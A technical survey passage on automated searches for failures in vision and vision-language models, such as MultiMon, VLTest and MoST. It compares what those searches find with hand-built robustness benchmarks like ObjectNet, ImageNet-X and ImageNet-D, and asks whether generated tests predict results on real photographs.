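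The teacher found all 24 new weaknesses in the first 51 rounds, and a further 10,872 graded answers added none. Hashmi and colleagues take this to mean that the catalogue had become complete enough to use, but the teacher may equally have run out of new things to test. The same model writes the question, supplies the expected answer and grades the reply, so if it misreads a sign, the mistake can affect all three steps. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that failures the teacher can't detect will be missing from the catalogue.

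The loop has some safeguards. If the teacher's verdict is still unreadable after a second try, the program leaves that answer out of the failure rate. When the teacher later writes training examples, it has to answer each one again from the image alone, and its answers must agree across repeated attempts. This removes unstable answers, but a teacher that misreads a sign the same way every time will still pass. The paper's description of the loop mentions no human check of the verdicts.

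Retraining offers some independent evidence for the diagnosis. Hashmi and colleagues trained some versions of the small model on examples aimed at the diagnosed weaknesses and others on the same amount of randomly chosen data. The best targeted version raised the average score on documents and text reading from 70.9 to 72.5, while the best random one scored 70.3. On perception, reasoning and following instructions, the targeted version stayed within 0.2 points of its original scores. The diagnosis was therefore useful for reading documents, but these results do little to confirm the rest of the catalogue.

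Small VLMs sometimes repeat a phrase or line without stopping. The repair of this failure was the most convincing because a simple program can detect the repetition, so no VLM has to judge it. On 395 prompts that called for long answers, the original model did this four times, and the model produced by targeted training and merging of specialist versions did it 17 times. Further training on pairs of good and looping answers reduced the count to one. The standard benchmarks had missed the problem because their answers are too short.

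### MultiMon: finding errors without knowing the right answer

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, had earlier found a way to detect some errors without knowing the right answer. If two inputs mean different things but produce the same output, that output must be wrong for at least one of them. Their system, MultiMon, looks for such pairs of inputs to CLIP's text network, which many image generators use to process prompts.

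MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection of captions. It keeps the 150 pairs that CLIP scores as most similar among those that DistilRoBERTa, a model trained only on text, scores below 0.7. "A table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" could form such a pair. GPT-4 then describes general patterns in these pairs, such as ignoring negation or words of quantity, and writes new pairs from each description. MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

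GPT-4 described 14 patterns. For 12 of them, CLIP gave at least half of the new pairs a similarity above 0.88, the level at which images generated from the two sentences often fail to show the difference. Without the 150 example pairs, GPT-4 came up with only two of the 14, so most of the patterns came from those examples and not from GPT-4's general knowledge.

Tong and colleagues then gave 100 new pairs to four image generators. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which pairs came from MultiMon. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% of pairs from a version that started with random captions. Because a pair could have one or two wrong images, between 40% and 80% of the individual images from MultiMon's pairs were wrong. Inputs shown in the paper's first version also failed about 70% of the time on two generators that don't rely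 on CLIP in the same way, although these inputs had been picked as striking examples.

CLIP's errors also affect searches that use it to check generated images. If CLIP represents "few" and "many" almost identically, its scores can't be used to check reliably whether an image shows the requested number of cups.

MultiMon uses DistilRoBERTa to judge which sentences differ in meaning. If DistilRoBERTa, like the model being tested, treats a sentence and its negation as nearly the same, MultiMon discards the pair. MultiMon therefore misses mistakes that both models make, just as a verifier misses failures when it makes the same mistakes as the tested model.

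Tong later led the work on MMVP, a set of questions about visual details such as orientation and viewpoint. *AMVICC* (2026) turns these questions into 600 prompts for three image generators, and people judge whether the resulting images show the intended details. VLMs then answer the original questions about the generated images. The human check is important because the generator may get wrong the detail that the question asks about. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists 27 specific ways image generators depart from their prompts.

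### Editing the image, the question or both

A search can also start from a question that people have already answered, then change the image or the wording without changing the answer. In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) do this for matching captions to images, checking statements about pairs of images, and answering short questions. Their program edits an image by encoding it as a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns, replacing the most common codes with others that range from similar to very different, and decoding the result. It edits the text by paraphrasing the sentence and substituting words.

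An edit can accidentally change the right answer. For example, a paraphrase that turns "two dogs" into "some dogs" may make a false statement true. Duan and colleagues therefore use a judge, Llama-4-Maverick, which comes from a different model family than any of the tested models. The judge is first given the original input with its known answer and checks whether the edited version still has the same answer. It isn't shown the tested model's reply at this stage, so the reply can't influence the check. It then judges the reply in a separate step.

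For the main version of the method, the judge confirmed 121,235 of 148,314 apparent failures, or 81.7%. In 14.8% of cases, the edit had changed the right answer, so a search that counted every changed reply as a failure would have wrongly included them. Graduate students then labelled a sample of the confirmed failures and found that between 88.8% and 94.6% were real, depending on the group of tests. This check did not measure how many real failures the judge had rejected.

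This judge's task is easier than that of Jain and colleagues' verifier, because it starts from an answer that people have supplied. But the search is narrower, because the questions come from existing datasets. The program also uses only questions that the tested model answers correctly before the edits, so it can't find failures on unedited inputs.

Duan and colleagues also check whether some failures require editing both the image and the text. They test four versions of each input: the original, the edited image with the original text, the original image with the edited text, and both edits together. A failure counts as joint only if the model is right on the first three and wrong on the last. Encoding and decoding an image can alter it, so the images in all four versions have been encoded and decoded.

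Two edits might still each push the model part of the way towards a wrong answer. For models that reveal their scores, let *m* be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one. Adding the separate effects of the two edits gives a predicted margin of

$$m_{\text{predicted}} = m_{\text{image}} + m_{\text{text}} - m_{\text{original}}$$

where the first two subscripts on the right show which part of the input was edited. Suppose the margin is 3 for the original, 1 with the edited image and 1.5 with the edited text. The prediction is −0.5, so the two effects together are enough to explain the failure. If the separate margins were 2 and 2.5, the prediction would be 1.5, and a wrong answer would point to an interaction between the edits. Only 16.5% of the joint failures with scores were interactions of this kind. Most were two ordinary weaknesses adding up.

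In *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models*, Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco (2026) present MoST, which asks a VLM to draw boxes around named objects and compares them with boxes that people drew, so it doesn't need a VLM judge. MoST blurs or distorts the image or adds fog to it, and changes the prompt by misspelling words, swapping in synonyms or adding irrelevant text. An evolutionary search looks for combinations that make the VLM's boxes worse while changing the image and prompt as little as possible.

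Weissl and colleagues tested four VLMs. On images with a single object, Qwen3-VL-4B's bounding boxes became badly wrong in 4.2% of searches that changed only the image, 43.2% of those that changed only the text and 52.6% of those that changed both. A test that varied only the images would have made this model look robust. Across all the models and scenes, changing both was rarely more effective than changing the text alone, but it usually needed smaller changes to the text.

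Kimi-VL often failed differently, by giving replies that Weissl and colleagues' program couldn't read. On images with several kinds of object, searches that changed both inputs produced bad boxes in only 16% of cases, but counting unreadable replies as well raised the figure to 92%. An engineer would need to fix the format of those replies before learning much about how well the model locates objects.

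An edited test can be unfair even when people drew its boxes. One text edit replaces "elephant" with the similar-sounding "ella font", and a person might not know what to look for either. In a study with 2,976 assessments, people considered 60% to 76% of the tests clear enough to attempt, depending on the model tested. Their agreement on which tests were clear was low, at 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance.

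The people who attempted a test still did much better than the VLMs. Their boxes overlapped the correct ones by 0.47 to 0.54 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the VLMs. Even when Weissl and colleagues scored every rejected test as zero, people averaged 0.30 to 0.42, so unclear tests can't explain all of the VLMs' failures.

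## The kinds of errors found, compared with hand-built benchmarks

Searches with image generators have found errors linked to snow, camera angles, missing objects and painted styles. Hand-built benchmarks cover many of the same conditions, so they can be used to check the searches. Two tests may both show that a condition makes a model worse but differ on how much. The size of an effect is harder to compare because a search reports the worst conditions it found, while most benchmarks report an average over conditions that nobody picked for being hard.

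### Background and setting

In PromptAttack's generated images, several classifiers mistook minivans in snowy forests for snowplows. ImageNet-9 measures the effect of backgrounds more generally. Its Mixed-Same version puts each object on a background from another picture of the same class, and its Mixed-Rand version uses a background from a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two, which Xiao and colleagues call the background gap, was between 6 and 14 percentage points for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

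The comparison with Mixed-Same is important because cutting and pasting lowers accuracy by itself. A ResNet-50 recognised 96.2% of the original pictures, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. About 14 of the 20 points it lost on Mixed-Rand were therefore not due to a mismatched background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) still uses ImageNet-9 but pairs the pictures individually, so that the object's pixels, position and size are the same in both.

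Xiao and colleagues also report a much larger worst-case figure. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier answer with the background's class. This figure can be high even if each background rarely fools the classifier. If a tester tried 3,600 backgrounds on each object, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the classifier, about 97% of the objects would have at least one background that did.

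A newer benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, replaces "same" and "random" with a scale. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes to get 1,137 empty backgrounds, and pasted in objects from other classes. They measured how unrelated two classes are from the weights in a classifier's last layer:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

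Here *u*ᵢ is the list of weights for class *i*. They combined the distances from ten classifiers, then tested 35 models. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most closely related backgrounds and the least related ones, and CLIP followed the same trend. The older models in ImageNet-9's tables are therefore not the only ones that depend on backgrounds. However, distances based on WordNet or on CLIP's text network gave curves of a different shape, so an engineer who judged relatedness by class names, rather than by an image classifier's weights, might not see a steady decline.

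Natural scenes caused most of the decline. In some scenes, more often human-related ones, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. The larger decline in natural scenes fits the generated failures reasonably well, since many involve flowers, snow or greenery.

Bersch and colleagues examined the inside of one vision transformer to explain its failures. In some, many patches of the picture still pointed to the right object, but the final answer didn't reflect them. Making better use of those patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop the fix. But most of the decline in accuracy came from cases where few patches pointed to the right object.

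ObjectNet's evidence on backgrounds is weaker than it looks. Barbu and colleagues had workers photograph each object in a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom. They report a 15-point difference between a ResNet-152's best and worst rooms, but they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging. *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) describes a version of ObjectNet with 18,574 photographs. If these cover the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, each class has about 41 photographs per room. The model was 29% accurate, so even if the room made no difference, chance would produce a gap of roughly 12 to 15 points between the best and worst of the four rooms. Barbu and colleagues don't mention correcting for this.

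The ImageNet-X results suggest that ordinary variation in backgrounds does little harm, which is compatible with severe failures on rare backgrounds. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested 2,200 models and found that background was one of the factors least associated with errors, which seems to contradict the findings above. Annotators had marked the background as unusual in about 80% of the photographs, and a factor that common can't have an error ratio above 1.25, even if it is present in every error. The researchers therefore assigned each photograph one main factor, the one closest to the annotator's written description. A photograph whose main peculiarity is its background probably shows an otherwise typical object, which makes it fairly easy to classify. ImageNet also contains few backgrounds as strange as a badminton court behind a plunger.

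The generated and hand-built tests show background effects in the same direction. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because the benchmarks' differences of 6 to 19 points are averages over many objects and settings, while the searches report selected cases.

### Accompanying objects

The DeepMind pipeline found that a ResNet-50 mistook crayfish in nets for chainlink fences. Vendrow and colleagues found that another ResNet-50 often failed on plates without food, recognising 6% of the empty plates they generated. Results from ObjectNet, a hand-built benchmark, support the finding about plates. A ResNet-152 tested on it recognised fewer than 5% of the plates, compared with 60% to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills. The workers who photographed the objects had to turn each one to a set angle, so most of the plates were presumably empty.

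A generated test and a benchmark of real photographs rarely agree this closely on the size of an effect. The match could still be partly luck, because the models differed and ObjectNet also showed the plates from odd angles, which could have caused many of the failures even if the plates had held food.

ImageNet-X provides the best evidence from a hand-built benchmark about extra objects. Photographs with several objects, or with one object blocking another, were among the hardest for most models, which is consistent with the example of the crayfish in a net. But some of these errors may be due to wrong labels, since Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's original labels were least accurate on the same kinds of photograph that models got wrong.

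### Colour, texture and material

ImageNet-X and Stylized-ImageNet both point to a weakness on texture. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the error rate was about twice as high as usual, or about a third, on photographs that were unusual mainly in texture. It was similarly high for photographs with occlusion or unusual subcategories, such as an uncommon breed of dog.

Stylized-ImageNet has a much larger effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests for ImageNet-D, a ResNet-101 fell from 67.7% on ImageNet to 22.7% on the stylized pictures. CLIP's ResNet-101, which was trained on captioned web pictures, scored almost the same on them, at 22.6%. The vision transformers with 32-pixel patches scored 42.3% with ImageNet training and 44.2% with CLIP's. For these four models, the architecture made more difference than the training data. The training data made a clear difference on ObjectNet, where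 CLIP's ResNet-101 scored 42.9% and the ordinary one scored 32.3%.

Generated textures gave a very different result. A large CLIP model recognised 94% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of objects with unusual textures, before Zhang and colleagues selected the failures. CLIP may still rely on texture, because a generated picture of a knitted backpack keeps the straps, the folds and a normal room around it, whereas Stylized-ImageNet repaints the whole picture. The sizes of the two results can't be compared, and the high score may also reflect how easy Stable Diffusion's pictures are in general.

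None of these benchmarks really varies the material of an object. Stylized-ImageNet changes surfaces without changing what an object is made of. An image generator can at least try to depict a leather version of every household object, which Barbu and colleagues couldn't ask people to find.

The evidence on colour is consistent. ImageNet-X lists it among the factors that models handle well, and changing only the colour of PromptAttack's minivans did not fool the classifier. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues warn that fixing one weakness can worsen another, since randomly altering colours in the training pictures made models more robust to colour and brightness but less robust to changes in pose.

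### Pose and viewpoint

Boreiko and colleagues found that a detector called a purple coupé a suitcase at one angle and a car after a ten-degree turn. ObjectNet contains no cars, but even if it did, it couldn't have revealed such a narrow failure, because its workers could only place objects to within about 20 degrees of the requested position.

ObjectNet provides evidence of a broader problem. Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers published between 2012 and 2018, and all of them were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on the same classes in ImageNet. Seven people named the objects in the photographs correctly about 95% of the time, so unrecognisable pictures can explain only a small part of the drop.

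How much of it came from pose is uncertain. Barbu and colleagues report differences of 20 points between the best and worst object rotations and 15 between the best and worst camera angles, calculated the same way as the difference between rooms. With three camera angles, chance alone would give a gap of about 10 points. They also say accuracy mostly returns to its usual level when they keep only the better-performing conditions, but choosing those conditions after seeing the results would raise the score even if the conditions had no effect.

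Their retraining experiment is more persuasive. Retraining the last layer of the ResNet-152 on eight photographs per class raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 per class raised it to only 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight photographs per class had typically added about 37 points. If the problem had been something simple about how phone photographs look, a few examples should have helped more. ImageNet-X, by contrast, lists pose among the factors that models handle well, probably because people who post pictures online mostly photograph things from familiar angles.

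The 40-point drop is out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, trained on pictures without labels, scores 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its 2023 predecessor, DINOv2. It also reports that two models trained on pictures with text, SigLIP 2 and PE, had overtaken the strongest model trained on labelled pictures. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced PE, still uses ObjectNet as a standard test of robustness. We can't tell from these gains whether the newer models have sharp failures at particular angles, because an average over 50 rotations would hide them.

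A model that compares pictures with text can lose points on ObjectNet because of how the classes are named. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) used ImageNet's class names to test BASIC, a model similar to CLIP, on ObjectNet, and suggests that more specific names would have improved the result.

### Image style and image quality

When Prabhu and colleagues turned photographs into paintings, accuracy fell for 14 of 15 classes. Two hand-built datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, test style on a larger scale. ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains 50,000 black-and-white drawings covering all 1,000.

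*DINOv2* (2023) compared several models on both sets, each with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet photographs added on top:

| Model | Training pictures | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet | 34.4% | 21.9% | 61.4 |
| iBOT | larger version of ImageNet | 51.0% | 38.5% | 43.9 |
| OpenCLIP | two billion web pictures with text | 87.8% | 66.4% | 45.3 |

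The painting result thus agrees with the benchmarks for models trained on ImageNet, but models trained on web pictures can be far better at recognising renditions. Three of these, CLIP, BASIC and ALIGN, are even more accurate on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, though ImageNet-R has fewer classes. *Combined Scaling* also found that giving BASIC more labelled ImageNet photographs made it less accurate on average across five robustness benchmarks. How much a model struggles with style depends heavily on its training, so a search on an old ResNet-50 is a poor guide to this weakness in current models.

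Some tests give the model a hint about an image's style. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) compares ImageNet-R pictures with the phrase "This is an artistic rendering of" followed by the class name, and it compares sketches with a phrase that mentions a sketch. A program that sorts photographs on a phone would not usually have this information in advance.

ImageNet-C tests how well models handle poor image quality, such as blur and digital noise. Its usual score is a model's error on each corruption divided by the error of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, then averaged across corruptions. A good score doesn't guarantee that a model handles changes in style, which ImageNet-R tests. In the table, iBOT scores slightly better than OpenCLIP on ImageNet-C but trails it by 37 points on ImageNet-R. DINOv3 reports the best robustness on ImageNet-C among the models it compares.

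The failures these searches find can't easily be checked against ImageNet-C, even for snow. ImageNet-C draws flakes over an unchanged photograph, so the road under a jeep stays bare. Imagen and Stable Diffusion cover the ground and change the whole setting, which seems to make a classifier predict "snowplow". A classifier could handle falling flakes well and still rely on white ground to recognise snowplows. For blur and noise, though, a short program works better than a written prompt, because it can add an exact amount of either to a real photograph without making its label wrong.

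### Demographic attributes

PromptAttack found that one classifier scored "ape" above "homo" in up to 25% of generated images of certain old African men. None of the benchmarks described here can be used to check this result. ObjectNet excludes people for privacy, and ImageNet-X records whether a person is blocking the object but not who the person is.

Other evidence from photographs shows that such differences occur. Wiles and colleagues cite a 2018 audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, which found that the accuracy of commercial gender classifiers varied across combinations of demographic groups. Gannamaneni and colleagues also found very high error rates for women in hats in a large set of labelled celebrity photographs. These results make it plausible that a classifier would fail more often on some groups than on others, but they don't support the particular error or the 25% figure. Checking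 those would require running the same classifier on photographs of the people concerned.

### Several conditions at once

PromptAttack found that a vision transformer often misclassified images of orange minivans in snowy forests, although no single condition was enough to cause frequent errors. Fixed benchmarks are badly suited to checking for errors that depend on a combination of conditions, because ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-OOC1k vary only the background, and the main analysis of ImageNet-X keeps one factor per photograph.

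ObjectNet varies several conditions together. Its four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but it has only about 160 photographs per class, so each class is missing most of them. The overall drop in accuracy may include the effect of awkward combinations, but nobody can identify them from the results. For the minivan, the best check on real images is still the 16 photographs that Metzen and colleagues found on the web.

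### The methods side by side

The table compares the main searches and benchmarks. The "ordinary failure rate" column shows whether a test also measures how often a model fails without the difficult condition. This matters because a 10% failure rate under that condition means little if the model fails 9% of the time without it.

| Search or benchmark | Source of images | Who sets the label | What can vary | Ordinary failure rate? | Cost | Blind spots |
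|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind pipeline | Imagen | The prompt | Whatever Imagen happens to draw | Yes, for Imagen's pictures | Up to nine million pictures for one rare error | Scenes Imagen rarely draws; causes that are hard to describe |
| PromptAttack | Stable Diffusion | The prompt | Listed conditions in combination | Only from a neutral prompt | 19,680 pictures for minivans | Unlisted conditions; failures in a minority of images |
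| LANCE | Edited photographs | The original label | One element of the caption | Yes, from the originals | Automatic, but few usable edits per class | Unintended changes |
| DILLEMA | Photographs redrawn from their edges | The original label | Details that shouldn't affect the answer | Yes, but the reported rate is implausibly low | Three seconds per picture | Damage caused by redrawing |
| HiBug2 | Existing photographs | Existing labels | Tags proposed by GPT | Yes | Tagging every photograph | Subgroups with fewer than ten photographs |
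| AdaVision | LAION-5B | The user | Anything the user searches for | Only from a plain search | 15 to 20 minutes per round | Topics the user doesn't try |
| ImageNet-D | Stable Diffusion | The prompt, checked by people | Background, texture or material | No, it contains only failures | 1,540 checking tasks | Pictures that any surrogate model recognised |
| ObjectNet | New photographs | Workers, checked by hand | Room, rotation, camera angle | Yes, but not for typical scenes | About 2,400 hours of photography | Outdoor scenes; large, fixed or living things |
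| ImageNet-9 | Cut and pasted photographs | ImageNet | Background | Yes, from Mixed-Same | Automatic once objects have boxes | Differences within its nine broad classes |
| ImageNet-OOC1k | Cut and pasted photographs | ImageNet | How related the background is | Yes, from related backgrounds | Human-supervised removal of objects | Natural placement of objects |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repainted photographs | ImageNet | Texture | Yes, from the originals | Automatic | Surroundings and pose |
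| ImageNet-C | Corrupted photographs | ImageNet | 15 corruptions at five strengths | Yes, from the originals | Automatic | Surroundings and pose |
| ImageNet-R | Web pictures | Search terms, checked by people | Style | Only from matching ImageNet classes | Collection and checking of 30,000 pictures | Styles nobody has posted online |
| ImageNet-X | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet | 16 factors | Yes | Annotation of 50,000 photographs | Rare conditions; wrong labels |

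*A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) similarly criticizes ObjectNet's coverage, noting that the dataset was designed to remove bias but is itself biased towards portable indoor objects.

### Do generated tests predict results on photographs?

*Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) sets out how to check an artificial benchmark. The researcher tests the same *n* models on real and artificial images. The mean absolute error is the average difference between a model's two scores, and it measures agreement on size. Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement on order:

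$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between model *i*'s two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Three models that scored 60%, 70% and 80% on photographs and 90%, 93% and 96% on generated images would have a perfect rank correlation, even though their scores on the generated images were far too high.

The most favourable result comes from *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021), which trained an image generator on the same photographs as the classifiers, then used the classifiers' accuracy on generated images to predict their accuracy on test photographs. On two datasets of small images, the predicted accuracies were close to the real ones, and accuracy on generated images ranked about nine in ten pairs of classifiers the same way as accuracy on test photographs. But the result concerns average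 accuracy on ordinary photographs. It is weak evidence about rare subgroups, because the generator would have had few examples of them to learn from.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used newer generators to make pictures from a vision-language model's descriptions of 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. For models trained only on the generated pictures, the error on other generated pictures roughly indicated the size of their error on real photographs. The paper claims only a "directional" indication, and models trained on photographs might behave differently.

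The same study explains why no such result can be a guarantee. A network can easily tell real photographs from generated pictures, even when people can't. In principle, a classifier could use that difference to classify generated pictures correctly and photographs incorrectly, and no test on generated pictures alone would expose it. Enough test pictures would eventually rule this out if the generator produced every kind of image found in the real world. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a classifier, but a milder version of the problem is easy to imagine, such as a model that is accurate on a generator's clean outlines but not on blurred ones.

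Artificial and real benchmarks can agree on the best model without reliably agreeing on the order of the rest. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested how well four models found road debris in real and artificial drone images. Google's Gemini came first on both sets, in all 10,000 resampled versions of each. But when the researchers cut the artificial set from 200 images to 76, the full ranking matched the real one in only 71% of the samples. All four models also reported more false objects in the artificial images. Gemini's steady lead suggests that the best of these four models was easy to identify.

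ImageNet-D allows a similar check on classifiers. The scores that Zhang and colleagues publish for ten classifiers give these rank correlations with ObjectNet's real photographs:

| Test set | Seven classifiers trained on ImageNet | All ten, including three versions of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-D | 0.43 | 0.77 |

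With seven models, a correlation below about 0.79 could easily be chance, as could one below about 0.65 with ten. Among the seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted the ranking on ObjectNet perfectly, and the generated pictures in ImageNet-D added nothing. Across all ten models, ImageNet accuracy was nearly useless as a predictor, and ImageNet-D was the best of the four, mainly because it ranked all three CLIP models above the rest. Ten models is a small sample, and the way Zhang and colleagues selected their pictures affects the scores. Still, the two older artificial sets, which researchers accept as benchmarks, predicted the ranking of all ten models on real photographs no better than ImageNet-D did.

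There is less evidence about particular conditions. Web photographs confirmed the expected error for only six of the DeepMind pipeline's 36 further pairs. The minivan error and the failure on empty plates also occurred on photographs. Conditions that seem to cause errors in generated tests therefore sometimes cause them on real images too, but researchers have checked too few cases, and chosen them too unevenly, to say how often.

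Failure rates on generated images often differ greatly from those on hand-built benchmarks, and the size of the difference varies by class. Wiles and colleagues' ResNet-50 failed about 17 times as often on ImageNet's flies as on Imagen's, 19 times as often on crayfish, and about 145 times as often on Persian cats. The ImageNet rates appear to be based on only 50 photographs per class, but the gap between the factors for flies and cats is too large for the small sample to explain. A tester therefore can't multiply a generated failure rate by a constant to get the real one. The direction of the difference can change too. The artificial drone images produced more false alarms than real ones, and the same ResNet-50 failed more often on DALL-E 2's ordinary flies than on ImageNet's.

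The failure rate on real photographs also depends on which photographs are used. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-101 failed on 32% of ImageNet's photographs and 68% of ObjectNet's. ObjectNet shows objects in arrangements that are unusual in homes, such as chairs lying on their backs in the washroom, so its rate doesn't predict how often a model will fail in daily use, and neither does a rate from generated images. A company that needs such a prediction has to test on a sample of the pictures its own system will receive.

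### Fixed sets and new searches

A fixed set lets researchers compare models on the same images. They have tested classifiers from 2012 and models from 2025 on ObjectNet, and the 13-point gain from DINOv2 to DINOv3 is meaningful because the photographs didn't change. The separate searches described here don't allow such comparisons. If a search finds 500 weaknesses in one model and 300 in another, the second model may be better, or the search may have been less suited to finding its weaknesses.

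But fixed test sets become less reliable over time, because developers choose models that do well on them and the pictures can end up in training data. Barbu and colleagues mention that a well-known set of bird photographs turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which cast doubt on some published results. They forbid training on ObjectNet and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that people can find copies in other collections, though this helps only if they search for them. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A came from the public web, so a model trained on billions of web pictures may well have seen some of their images.

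A search can generate new pictures for each model that can't have been in its training data, and can look for weaknesses that nobody thought of when the older benchmarks were made. The results depend on the generator. The flower that misled Wiles and colleagues' classifier in pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 had little effect in pictures from Stable Diffusion. There it raised failures only from one to two in 30 pictures, while the net raised them from four to 16. A team that repeats a search two years later with a better generator may find different weaknesses in the same model. Saving the pictures solves that problem but makes them another fixed set.
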